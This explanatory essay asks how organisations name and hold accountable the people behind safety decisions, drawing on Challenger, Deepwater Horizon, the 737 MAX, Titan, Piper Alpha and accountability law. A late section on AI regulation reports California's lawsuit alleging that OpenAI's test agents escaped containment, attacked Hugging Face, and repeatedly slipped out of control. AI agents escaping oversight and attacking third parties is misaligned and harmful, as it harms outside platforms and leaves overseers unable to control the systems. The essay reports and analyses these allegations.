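A different voting rule at the top would not have saved Challenger. Even if Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had needed a unanimous vote, they would still have launched, because none of them knew of Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's managers already had a veto, since Hardy would not launch if they objected. But their company depended on Marshall's business, and they gave up the veto in half an hour. The rule that failed was the one for reporting problems, which let Mulloy and Reinartz judge whether their own problem was serious enough to report up the chain.

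Columbia's managers could have obtained the information but did not seek it. Either a sole decision-maker or a committee might have done better with a duty to investigate any unexplained damage. Starliner is the clearest failure of the decision rule itself, because for weeks people could not tell whose decision it was.

The battery company's chief executive could, without doing anything wrong, approve the shipment unaware of a serious safety concern, as Aldrich approved the Challenger launch. This could happen if the head of product writes "thermal concerns discussed and resolved" on a slide, which is roughly what Lucas was told at five on the morning of the launch. It would be safer for the chief executive to poll the five reviewers by name on Monday and have the fifth answer for the heat tests in person.

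## Divided command, unchecked command and the right to stop work

For weeks in 2024, people at NASA could not tell who would decide how Starliner's crew came home, but they had time to find out. In 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were also unsure who would decide, and they had only minutes to act. In other disasters, one person was clearly in charge and no one could stop him. Some hazardous industries try to guard against both problems by letting any worker halt a job.

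### Two leaders on one rig

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing a well for the oil company BP, about 40 miles off Louisiana. The rig floated above the well and used thrusters to stay in position. Its owner, Transocean, had given it two leaders. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when it moved between wells and in any emergency. Under the operations manual, only one of them could be in charge at a time, and they were supposed to announce a handover on the loudspeakers whenever possible.

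At about 9.50 p.m. mud and gas burst out of the well, and two explosions followed. The rig's emergency disconnect system (EDS) was designed to seal the well and release the rig, which would have cut off the fire's fuel. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) reconstructs what happened on the bridge. The subsea supervisor arrived and told the master that he was disconnecting. "No, calm down. We're not EDSing," the master replied. The supervisor pressed the button anyway, with the agreement of a BP manager standing beside the panel. The panel seemed to respond normally, but there was no hydraulic power and the rig stayed attached. About five minutes later the installation manager reached the bridge. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order, and the supervisor replied that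 he had already pressed the button.

The master was asking permission from the man he should already have replaced in command. The Coast Guard could not establish whether he was indecisive, badly trained or confused by the lack of a formal handover of authority. He had not known that he was allowed to activate the system. His training in the company's safety procedures had consisted of a slide presentation whose contents he could not remember.

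Nobody ashore seems to have worried about the arrangement beforehand. At a hearing that August, an investigator asked Transocean manager Paul Johnson about the importance of knowing who is in charge in an emergency. "It never occurred to me to ask," he answered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010).

The confusion may not have changed the outcome. The rig was registered in the Marshall Islands, whose maritime authority ran its own inquiry. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) accepts that people were unsure who could decide, but finds no sign that this caused the disaster. The explosions had probably damaged the control lines to the well. The authority had reason to play down the issue, because its own clerical error in classifying the rig had allowed Transocean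 to divide the command. But its conclusion fits the sequence of events, since the supervisor ignored the master and pressed the button, and nothing happened. If the control lines had survived and the supervisor had obeyed the master, the five-minute wait for the installation manager could have mattered a great deal.

The division of responsibility between the companies was also unclear. BP held the lease and Transocean owned the rig, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) found that American law left the extent of a drilling contractor's responsibility for safety uncertain. Under British law, a "duty holder" is "in overall control" of the installation and coordinates safety for every company on it. In British waters, Transocean would have been the duty holder and BP would have remained responsible for designing a safe well, so neither could have assumed that the other would take the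 blame.

American rules on command have since become clearer. Regulations from 2013 in the eCFR require an offshore operator to identify one person with "ultimate work authority". Everyone on board must know who that is at all times, including when the authority passes to somebody else.

### Scattered knowledge at Boeing

Command can also be divided when several people each approve part of a product and nobody understands the whole. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

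Boeing had intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise. For example, US prosecutors later said that some officials assessing the aircraft's airworthiness at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, knew that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not. Unaware of the change, that group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

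The home battery could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one team raises the charging current after the fifth reviewer has finished the heat tests. Each team's report is accurate, but nobody has tested the battery now in the lorries. A person who had to understand and sign for the complete product would be more likely to notice.

Congressional investigators thought that much of the missing information about MCAS had been withheld deliberately. Their report described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and pressure to keep costs down and meet the production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that Boeing employees did some of the certification work.

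Scattered knowledge and concealment need different remedies. If the facts are scattered, a company can make one person responsible for putting them together. But if staff are hiding facts to protect a schedule, a person in charge who depends on the same schedule may hide them too. In that case, someone outside the programme needs the power to demand the documents and refuse approval, which is roughly what NASA wanted from its technical authorities. The two problems also make each other worse, since leaving something out is easier when no outsider expects to see the whole design.

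### One man in charge of Titan

Command was clear at OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, had designed the submersible Titan and was piloting it in June 2023 when the hull imploded, killing him and the four other people on board. The Coast Guard published its findings two years later (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). It concluded that Rush had ignored safety warnings, avoided regulations and been negligent (Michigan Public, 2025).

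Rush insisted on a carbon-fibre hull even though scale models had failed in tests and others in the industry opposed the material, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. The window was rated for 2,130 feet, about a sixth of the depth of the Titanic. In 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, objected in writing to the hull and the window, and the company dismissed him. The same year, more than three dozen people from the industry signed a letter urging OceanGate to have Titan independently certified.

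OceanGate never had Titan certified by an outside body. Rush thought that certification was too slow for a new design. People aboard heard a loud bang at the end of a dive in July 2022, and sensors on the hull recorded a lasting change. According to PortNews, the Coast Guard found that the company had not investigated such anomalies and that its workplace culture suppressed safety concerns. Short of money, OceanGate then left Titan outdoors for the Canadian winter, and temperature changes weakened the hull further, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

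Rush held several jobs that should belong to different people who can check one another. As the designer, he was attached to his design. As the pilot, he judged whether each dive was safe. As chief executive, he needed the passengers' money and could dismiss anyone who disagreed. An airline captain also has final authority, but did not design the aircraft and does not employ the inspectors.

Sharing the danger, as Rush fully did, does not guarantee that a decision-maker will be careful. Personal risk may restrain somebody who would knowingly endanger others, but it does little to correct a sincere mistake. Titan had also reached the wreck more than a dozen times before it failed, and each return must have made the critics look too cautious.

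Independent certification would have forced Rush to persuade somebody he could not dismiss, but it does not guarantee safety. Deepwater Horizon had all its certificates. The U.S. Coast Guard found that a certification body surveyed the rig in September 2009 and noted nothing that affected its ability to prevent a fire or explosion. BP's auditors then found problems with the fire and gas systems, the ventilation and the fire doors. The certification body returned in December, reported no deficiencies and described the rig as clean and acceptable. A company choosing an outside reviewer should therefore ask what the reviewer will test.

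### Who may stop the work

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on long periods of observation aboard American aircraft carriers. Despite the carriers' steep hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior, and was obliged to do so if something was dangerously wrong. Officers might later criticise the sailor's judgment, but they did not punish mistakes and often publicly praised correct calls.

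The promise not to punish mistakes is essential because most justified stops, like most justified go-arounds, turn out to have been unnecessary. If sailors stop landings that each have a 1 per cent chance of ending in a crash, they are right each time, even though 99 of every 100 aircraft would have landed safely. An officer who counts those 99 stops as errors will soon teach the crew to wait until they are nearly certain of a crash.

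Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power. A worker who notices a defect pulls the andon cord, which lights a signal and summons a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, and it doesn't stop at all if they fix the problem by then. This makes it easy to pull the cord over something small or uncertain, because the worker is asking for help and doesn't have to prove that the whole factory should stop.

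At General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, workers had learned never to stop the line. Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant together in 1984, rehired most of the old workforce and gave them a cord they could pull to stop the line. Quality improved dramatically. The new managers also changed much else, including training and how teams were organised, so the cord alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the rehired workers had evidently been able to spot defects earlier, when no one wanted to hear about them.

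The 2013 offshore rules turned the idea into law. Anyone on an American offshore installation may stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal", and whoever receives the instruction must obey at once. Only the person with ultimate work authority may restart the job. That person must first determine that the danger has passed, and must document the decision. Anyone can therefore stop dangerous work without knowing how to make it safe, and there is a record of who decided to resume. At AI companies, by contrast, generally only senior people or a board can block a release.

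The offshore right to stop work applies only when danger is imminent, meaning that somebody could reasonably expect it to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. Two unexplained hot battery cells in a warehouse might not qualify. A company that adopted this rule for product launches would need to broaden it so that reviewers could stop a release over an unresolved doubt, because by the time the danger is imminent, the batteries are already in people's garages.

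### When people don't use it

A right to stop work also depends on people recognising that something is wrong. On a carrier, sailors set the machinery that catches each landing aircraft according to its weight and speed, and up to a dozen people may listen as the settings are repeated over shared channels. Rochlin and colleagues observed that experienced listeners barely attended to the words but reacted almost instantly to anything unexpected. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting destroying an aircraft.

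Deepwater Horizon's crew had much less information. They routinely set some gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people at night. When other alarms sounded on the bridge, a watch officer had controls that could shut down the engines, to keep them from igniting the gas. Nobody had trained her to use the controls in that situation, and she knew of no procedure that required it. Shutting down the engines was also dangerous, because without power the rig could drift and damage its connection to the well. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the engine-room explosion, but the Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator was not convinced that it would have.

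Transocean already had a stop-work policy, and the crew had a reason to use it hours earlier. A test of the well's seal gave different pressure readings in two places where they should have matched. People on the rig suggested explanations, including a "bladder effect", that later analysis did not support. Shortly before 8 p.m. the Transocean crew and BP's representative agreed that the test had succeeded. Everyone had the right to stop the job, but they had persuaded themselves that there was no reason to. In that situation, a right to stop also needs a rule, such as a ban on continuing until somebody has explained the readings.

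Even aboard a carrier, the right to stop work doesn't extend very far up the chain of command. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation whose members are visibly reluctant to admit they aren't ready. On one ship, the Navy cut the training period by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. A sailor could halt a landing, much as an airline's first officer can call for a go-around, but not the exercise. A battery company might similarly let any worker stop the assembly line but give nobody below the chief executive a way to stop the launch.

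### Piper Alpha

The North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha shows how much harm a failure to stop work can do. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without realising that the previous shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline network. Their crews kept producing after they learned that Piper was on fire, and the pressure pushed oil back through Piper's broken pipes and into the flames. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst a gas pipeline from Tartan, and the fire became enormous.

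Claymore went on pumping for about an hour while its manager tried to contact the company's office ashore and resisted a colleague who urged him to shut down. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, put more weight on the managers' lack of preparation for an emergency on a connected platform than on the explanation often given in popular accounts, that they had no authority to stop without permission. A manager who has that authority but feels he must telephone first may act the same way as one who lacks it.

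The disaster killed 165 people from the platform and two rescuers. An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper, because the gas pipelines already contained enough fuel to destroy the platform. But it would have reduced the oil fire heating those pipelines, and might have given people more time to escape.

The conditions that make stopping easy on a flight deck were missing at Claymore. Halting production was expensive, and restarting it would take time. The danger was on another platform, Piper, where the explosion had disabled the control room, so the people who most needed the oil to stop could not ask. Nobody had agreed beforehand that a fire on Piper should automatically stop production on the other platforms. With such a rule, the managers would not have had to decide while they still hoped the fire was small.

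On Piper Alpha, many men gathered in the accommodation block and waited for instructions from the platform's manager, who never organised an evacuation. Most of those who stayed there died, and many of the survivors had decided for themselves to leave. In an emergency like this, a single commander is useful only while he can command, so everyone else needs to know what to do without orders.

When connected installations work together on one operation, American regulations now require the company to give one person ultimate authority over all of them. Such a rule would have settled who could shut down Claymore, provided that person was not on Piper.

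### Deference to expertise

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations manage unexpected events, call another response to emergencies "deference to expertise". In their account, organisations that handle danger well let whoever knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank, and return authority to the usual hierarchy when the emergency is over.

The idea grew out of research on high-reliability organisations, including the carrier study. One senior officer told Rochlin and colleagues that the ship seemed to have several structures laid over one another, each taking effect for a different task. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another, and a superior decided only when they deadlocked, which was rare. Yet the researchers thought rank mattered, calling it the "lubricant" that made the informal arrangements work, because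 people whose positions are secure can give way without risking them.

This is a serious challenge to having one fixed decider. On Deepwater Horizon, the subsea supervisor knew the disconnect system better than the master did, and he was right to press the button. If the master had been a better leader, he would have asked the supervisor what to do. A rule that always gives the decision to the same person will sometimes give it to the wrong one, particularly in a kind of emergency nobody anticipated.

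But somebody has to recognise who the expert is, and in a crisis people may defer to the most confident person instead. When authority moves informally, two people can also end up with it, or nobody. The pilots of Air France 447 took control from each other without making clear who had it. The offshore rules offer a compromise by letting authority shift but requiring that everyone know when it does.

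Deferring to experts is also much easier to defend on technical questions than on how much danger to accept. The subsea supervisor was the best judge of how to disconnect the rig, and the battery company's fifth reviewer should have the last word on what the heat tests found, but not on whether the danger is acceptable. Unlike the master of the burning rig, the chief executive also has time to learn from the reviewer before deciding.

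### Studying only the successes

A large weakness in the evidence for these practices is that Rochlin and colleagues deliberately chose organisations that appeared to succeed: aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity grid. They acknowledged that they had not finished comparing these with other organisations. If 90 per cent of organisations with excellent safety records let anyone stop work, but so do 90 per cent of those with terrible records, the right to stop work doesn't explain the difference. At least one organisation that suffered a catastrophe, Transocean, had such a policy.

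Successful organisations have useless habits as well as useful ones. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old story about a gun crew whose drill included a step nobody could explain, until a First World War veteran recognised it as holding the horses, which the army no longer used. A researcher who studied only good gun crews might have recommended the step to everyone. The book also points out that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, which might not be typical of the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only one of a carrier's jobs.

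The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Over that period, carriers gained angled decks, better landing aids and radar control of approaching aircraft, and the Navy came to operate far fewer planes. The totals therefore can't show how much of the drop in losses was due to sailors' right to stop work.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object more fundamentally that reliability and safety are different things. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system can be unsafe even when every component is reliable. MCAS, for example, pushed the nose down when the sensor reading indicated a steep angle, as Boeing had designed it to. They also criticise the rival view that serious accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. In their view, safety depends on how the whole system is designed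 and controlled. People on a flight deck or an assembly line can't see all of that, even if they are free to stop work.

The case for a right to stop therefore rests less on the carriers' record than on how cheap and safe it is to pause.

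## Making a named decision-maker answerable

A rule can make clear who decides without ensuring that this person has to explain a bad decision or loses anything because of it. Eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal fines and penalties. Prosecutors also charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, but dropped those charges in 2015. One supervisor admitted a pollution offence and got ten months' probation, a jury acquitted the other of the same offence, and nobody went to prison.

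### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and would rather ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and acted freely and knowingly.

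The answers depend on how one describes the outcome. Writing after the oil spill, Thompson pointed out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm", but somebody did fail to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, after a fire at the battery company, investigators might be unable to say who caused it, but they could probably say who decided that two hot cells needed no explanation. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance, because executives should expect the kinds of mistake that organisations commonly make, even if they may not foresee a particular mistake by a particular team.

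Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees write in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that claims of missing responsibility are often "too quick". Suppose three managers approve the battery when two approvals would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that it would have shipped without their signature. But each signature was needed to make a sufficient pair with either of the others. On the account of causation that Braham and van Hees favour, this makes all three managers causes. A manager who could have refused to sign then has little excuse.

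Thompson accepts that the blame assigned to individuals may not account for the whole disaster. He proposes finding out who did what, then giving named people the job of overseeing the parts of the organisation that failed. If those parts fail again, it will be clear who must answer for them. He admits that this involves more people, but their jobs are precisely defined. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. It blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, which gave reformers no particular office to redesign.

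He is equally wary of leaders who announce that they take responsibility. In politics, such leaders typically face few consequences, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else responsible.

### When having to answer improves judgment

Penalties can come too late to help, so it matters whether people make better decisions when they expect to answer for them. Often they don't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the question for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

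One of Tetlock's early experiments, published in 1983, shows that the timing of accountability matters. Participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not make this mistake, but those who learned it only afterwards did, because they had already formed an impression and only had to defend it.

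Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that

- has views they don't know,
- cares about accuracy,
- cares about how they decide more than about the result,
- is reasonably well informed, and
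- has a legitimate reason to ask.

When people don't know what their audience wants to hear, they can't take the easy course of saying it and have to anticipate objections from several directions. The battery company's chief executive should therefore tell the head of product at the start of the project that a panel will question the decision, and should not reveal a preference for launching on Monday.

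An experiment resembling a launch decision supports the third condition, being judged on the process. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that students who had backed a product that then did badly put less additional money into it if they expected to be judged on how they decided than if they expected to be judged only on results. A manager whose reputation depends on the result may see another gamble as the only way to save that reputation.

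This advantage has not held up everywhere. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that judging people on their process improved their estimates when each clue contributed to the answer independently, but not when the clues interacted. A battery fault may well involve such interactions, since a warm cell and a fast charger can each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. People accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others, and those accountable for both got some of each benefit. But the forecasters repeatedly learned whether they had been right, while someone who approves a few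 dangerous products a year seldom finds out. It therefore seems better to question the decision-maker's process for releases, and to judge results only on smaller predictions, such as cell temperatures.

Professionals may also respond to accountability differently from students. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. When held accountable, they sometimes stressed information that the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. A head of product may answer to the sales department, the chief executive and a safety panel, but may not depend on the safety panel for a bonus.

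Research on accountability is extensive but scattered, and little of it concerns physical danger. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 experiments, with participants ranging from auditors to boys at football academies. Hall (2015) lists harms that such studies have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed staff appraisals.

### Four laws that name a person

The law in several industries now holds a particular person accountable, rather than leaving companies to arrange accountability themselves. These laws differ in what that person must sign and what they could lose.

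| Law | Who is named | What they answer for | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation safety management rules (14 CFR Part 5) | An accountable executive | The safety policy, and the company's safety performance | Mainly fines for the company, or loss of its certificate |
| EU medicines law | A Qualified Person | That each batch meets the manufacturing rules and the drug's authorisation | The authorities can suspend the person |
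| Britain's Senior Managers Regime | Senior managers whom a regulator has approved | A written list of their own responsibilities | A personal fine or a ban from the job |
| The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | The chief executive and the finance chief | The accuracy of each quarterly and annual report | Repayment of bonuses; up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate |

The aviation rule requires the accountable executive to have final authority over operations and to control the money and staff those operations need. An airline therefore can't give the title to a safety manager who has to ask someone else for a budget. But the rule creates no special penalty for the executive, so the penalties for a breach fall mostly on the company. The FAA first imposed the rule on airlines and in 2024 extended it to charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers.

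The Qualified Person's job involves the decision most like the battery company's decision to release a product. A drug manufacturer in the European Union must have at least one Qualified Person, usually with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and at least two years' practical experience. Each batch stays in quarantine until a Qualified Person certifies it, so delay keeps the drug off the market. If the fifth reviewer had this job, no lorry could leave without her signature, even if the head of product wanted it to. She would still work for the company, but she would also have a professional standing to lose.

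It is hard to show that the arrangement prevents bad batches, because every manufacturer in the EU must follow it, which leaves no comparison group. It doesn't prevent all of them. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, after finding a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from one Chinese factory. The factory had changed its process in 2012. Qualified Persons had been certifying the drug ever since, but the required tests did not cover that impurity.

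Britain designed its regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when few senior bankers were penalised because responsibility for the losses was spread across many committees and departments. Since 2016, a bank has had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove they hadn't.

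One of its few cases concerns a technical launch. When the bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, many had trouble reaching their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to check the supplier's assurance that it was ready. The case is a useful precedent for anyone who approves a product without checking reports that concerns have been resolved.

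Fines like this have been rare. The best known came in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the regulators, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they may have been reluctant to criticise it to their own supervisor.

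Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executives of both companies claimed not to have known about the frauds. The Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, as far as they know, its report is not misleading, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. The second certification is more relevant to safety. Arnold Aldrich, NASA's shuttle program manager, could have truthfully certified that he had heard of no objection from Thiokol to launching Challenger. He would have had to think harder before certifying that any serious objection was bound to reach him.

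To convict someone of signing a false certificate, prosecutors must prove that the person knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face the charge. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. A civil court, which requires less proof, later ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. Bonuses are easier to recover. In 2011 the former head of CSK Auto agreed to give back $2.8 million in bonuses and share profits after other people's misconduct had inflated the company's accounts, although the authorities never accused him of taking part.

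It isn't clear that the signatures made accounts more trustworthy. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent financial reports were accurate. One study found that share prices hardly moved in response to the sworn statements, while another found that bank shares rose. Investors may have learned little because nearly all the executives signed.

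### What goes wrong

A company or a prosecutor can choose a scapegoat, someone whose name was on a document but who had little control over what happened. In 2021 US prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with deceiving the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft. He was the only person they charged over the two crashes. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS either, and a jury quickly acquitted him. Whatever Forkner knew, he hadn't designed MCAS or set the schedule. Most scapegoats would fail the aviation rule's test, which is whether the named person controls the money and the staff.

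Signing can also turn into box-ticking. Many chief executives responded to Sarbanes–Oxley by asking the managers below them to sign similar certificates, and those managers asked the same of the people below them. This can expose a problem when someone refuses to sign, but it can also lead each person to sign because they trust the one below. The valsartan case is more worrying because the Qualified Persons may have checked everything on their list.

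Penalties are hard to set at the right level. Suppose the battery company's head of product will get a £20,000 bonus for launching on Monday, cares only about money, and has a one-in-four chance of being penalised if the battery proves unsafe. Launching pays whenever

£20,000 > chance of danger × ¼ × penalty.

The penalty would have to be £8 million to deter the head of product from launching at a 1 per cent chance of danger. With a fine the size of Abarca's, launching would pay until the chance of danger reached 98 per cent. Real managers also have consciences and reputations, but on this calculation a modest fine does little to offset a launch bonus.

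Abolishing the bonus is much cheaper than an £8 million fine, but it leaves the head of product with nothing to gain by launching. Any penalty then makes never launching the safest choice for them, and the result is too much caution, as with drug reviewers. A company can reduce this caution by making the decision-maker explain decisions to hold a product as well as decisions to release one, and by not punishing someone who asked the right questions but was unlucky.

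None of this works on someone nobody can dismiss. In 2018 US regulators sued Elon Musk over a tweet claiming that he had secured the money to take Tesla private. Musk paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years, but he remained chief executive and said the fine had been worth it. Nobody could dismiss OceanGate's Stockton Rush either. Britain's regime partly addresses this problem, because the regulator has to approve a bank's chief executive and can later ban that person from the industry, whereas a board full of the founder's friends is unlikely to reject or remove the founder.

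### AI law in December 2026

The laws and bills on advanced AI mostly bind companies. The EU comes closest to naming people, through a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers show they are complying with its AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that compares developers' safety policies with the Code, signatories agree to assign and document responsibility for systemic risks (the large-scale dangers of the most capable models) at every level of the company. At least one member of the management body supports and monitors the work, someone such as the head of internal audit checks it, and a committee or independent body oversees it. Those responsible must also get enough staff, money, computing power and information, much as the aviation rule requires.

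Under the Code, the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. That would rule out the battery company's head of product. But an AI company chooses these people without a regulator's approval, and the company pays any fines under the AI Act, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. They must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and the law protects those staff from retaliation. It does not require any particular officer to sign the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*,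 reported that lawmakers had given up liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Three bills in Congress would go further, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety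 standards.

| Measure | Status | Names a person inside the company? | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force, voluntary | Yes, in management and audit roles | The company, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | The company |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not in the published summaries | Developers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Not in the published summaries | Developers, which could not release without approval |
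| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Since revised | Not in the sponsor's summary | Developers; wilful breach of an emergency order is a crime |

The criminal provision in the last row might apply to an individual. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that, under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could temporarily suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilfully ignoring it would be a crime. An executive might therefore be prosecuted for defying the order, but not for approving a dangerous model before the government had noticed it.

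Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Those liable could include individuals who run an agent, but a large developer would still have the problem of many hands.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how accountability works when the law names only companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state sued in November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state alleges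 that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The defendants in California's suit against OpenAI are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", standard placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea of blaming machines and insisted that "OpenAI is responsible", as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Bonta also called on the people who create and operate the machines to accept responsibility, but the state has so far named no executive or other individual as a defendant.

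Suing the company makes sense, because it has the money and can change how it tests models. But a lawsuit still leaves Thompson's narrower questions open, such as who decided to run those agents without the usual safeguards and who was supposed to be watching. The attack also happened during testing, so a company that names a decision-maker only for releases would have nobody to ask about it.

The entrepreneur Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argued in Fortune that the law should punish the heads of AI companies, and not only their firms, if they knowingly endanger people. Requiring proof that they knew would make such a law fairer but also easier to escape, as the Scrushy trial suggests. Executives might avoid asking about dangers to reduce their risk of prison. A better law might also require them to make sure that bad news reaches them, as Sarbanes–Oxley does, so that they would have to explain why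 they did not know about a danger.

### Could an AI agent own the decision?

The software developer Simon Willison thinks companies should never list an AI agent as the directly responsible individual, because a machine, unlike a person, can't take accountability for its actions. He cites a 1979 IBM training slide, which states that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Some companies will be tempted to list an agent as they hand more work to AI.

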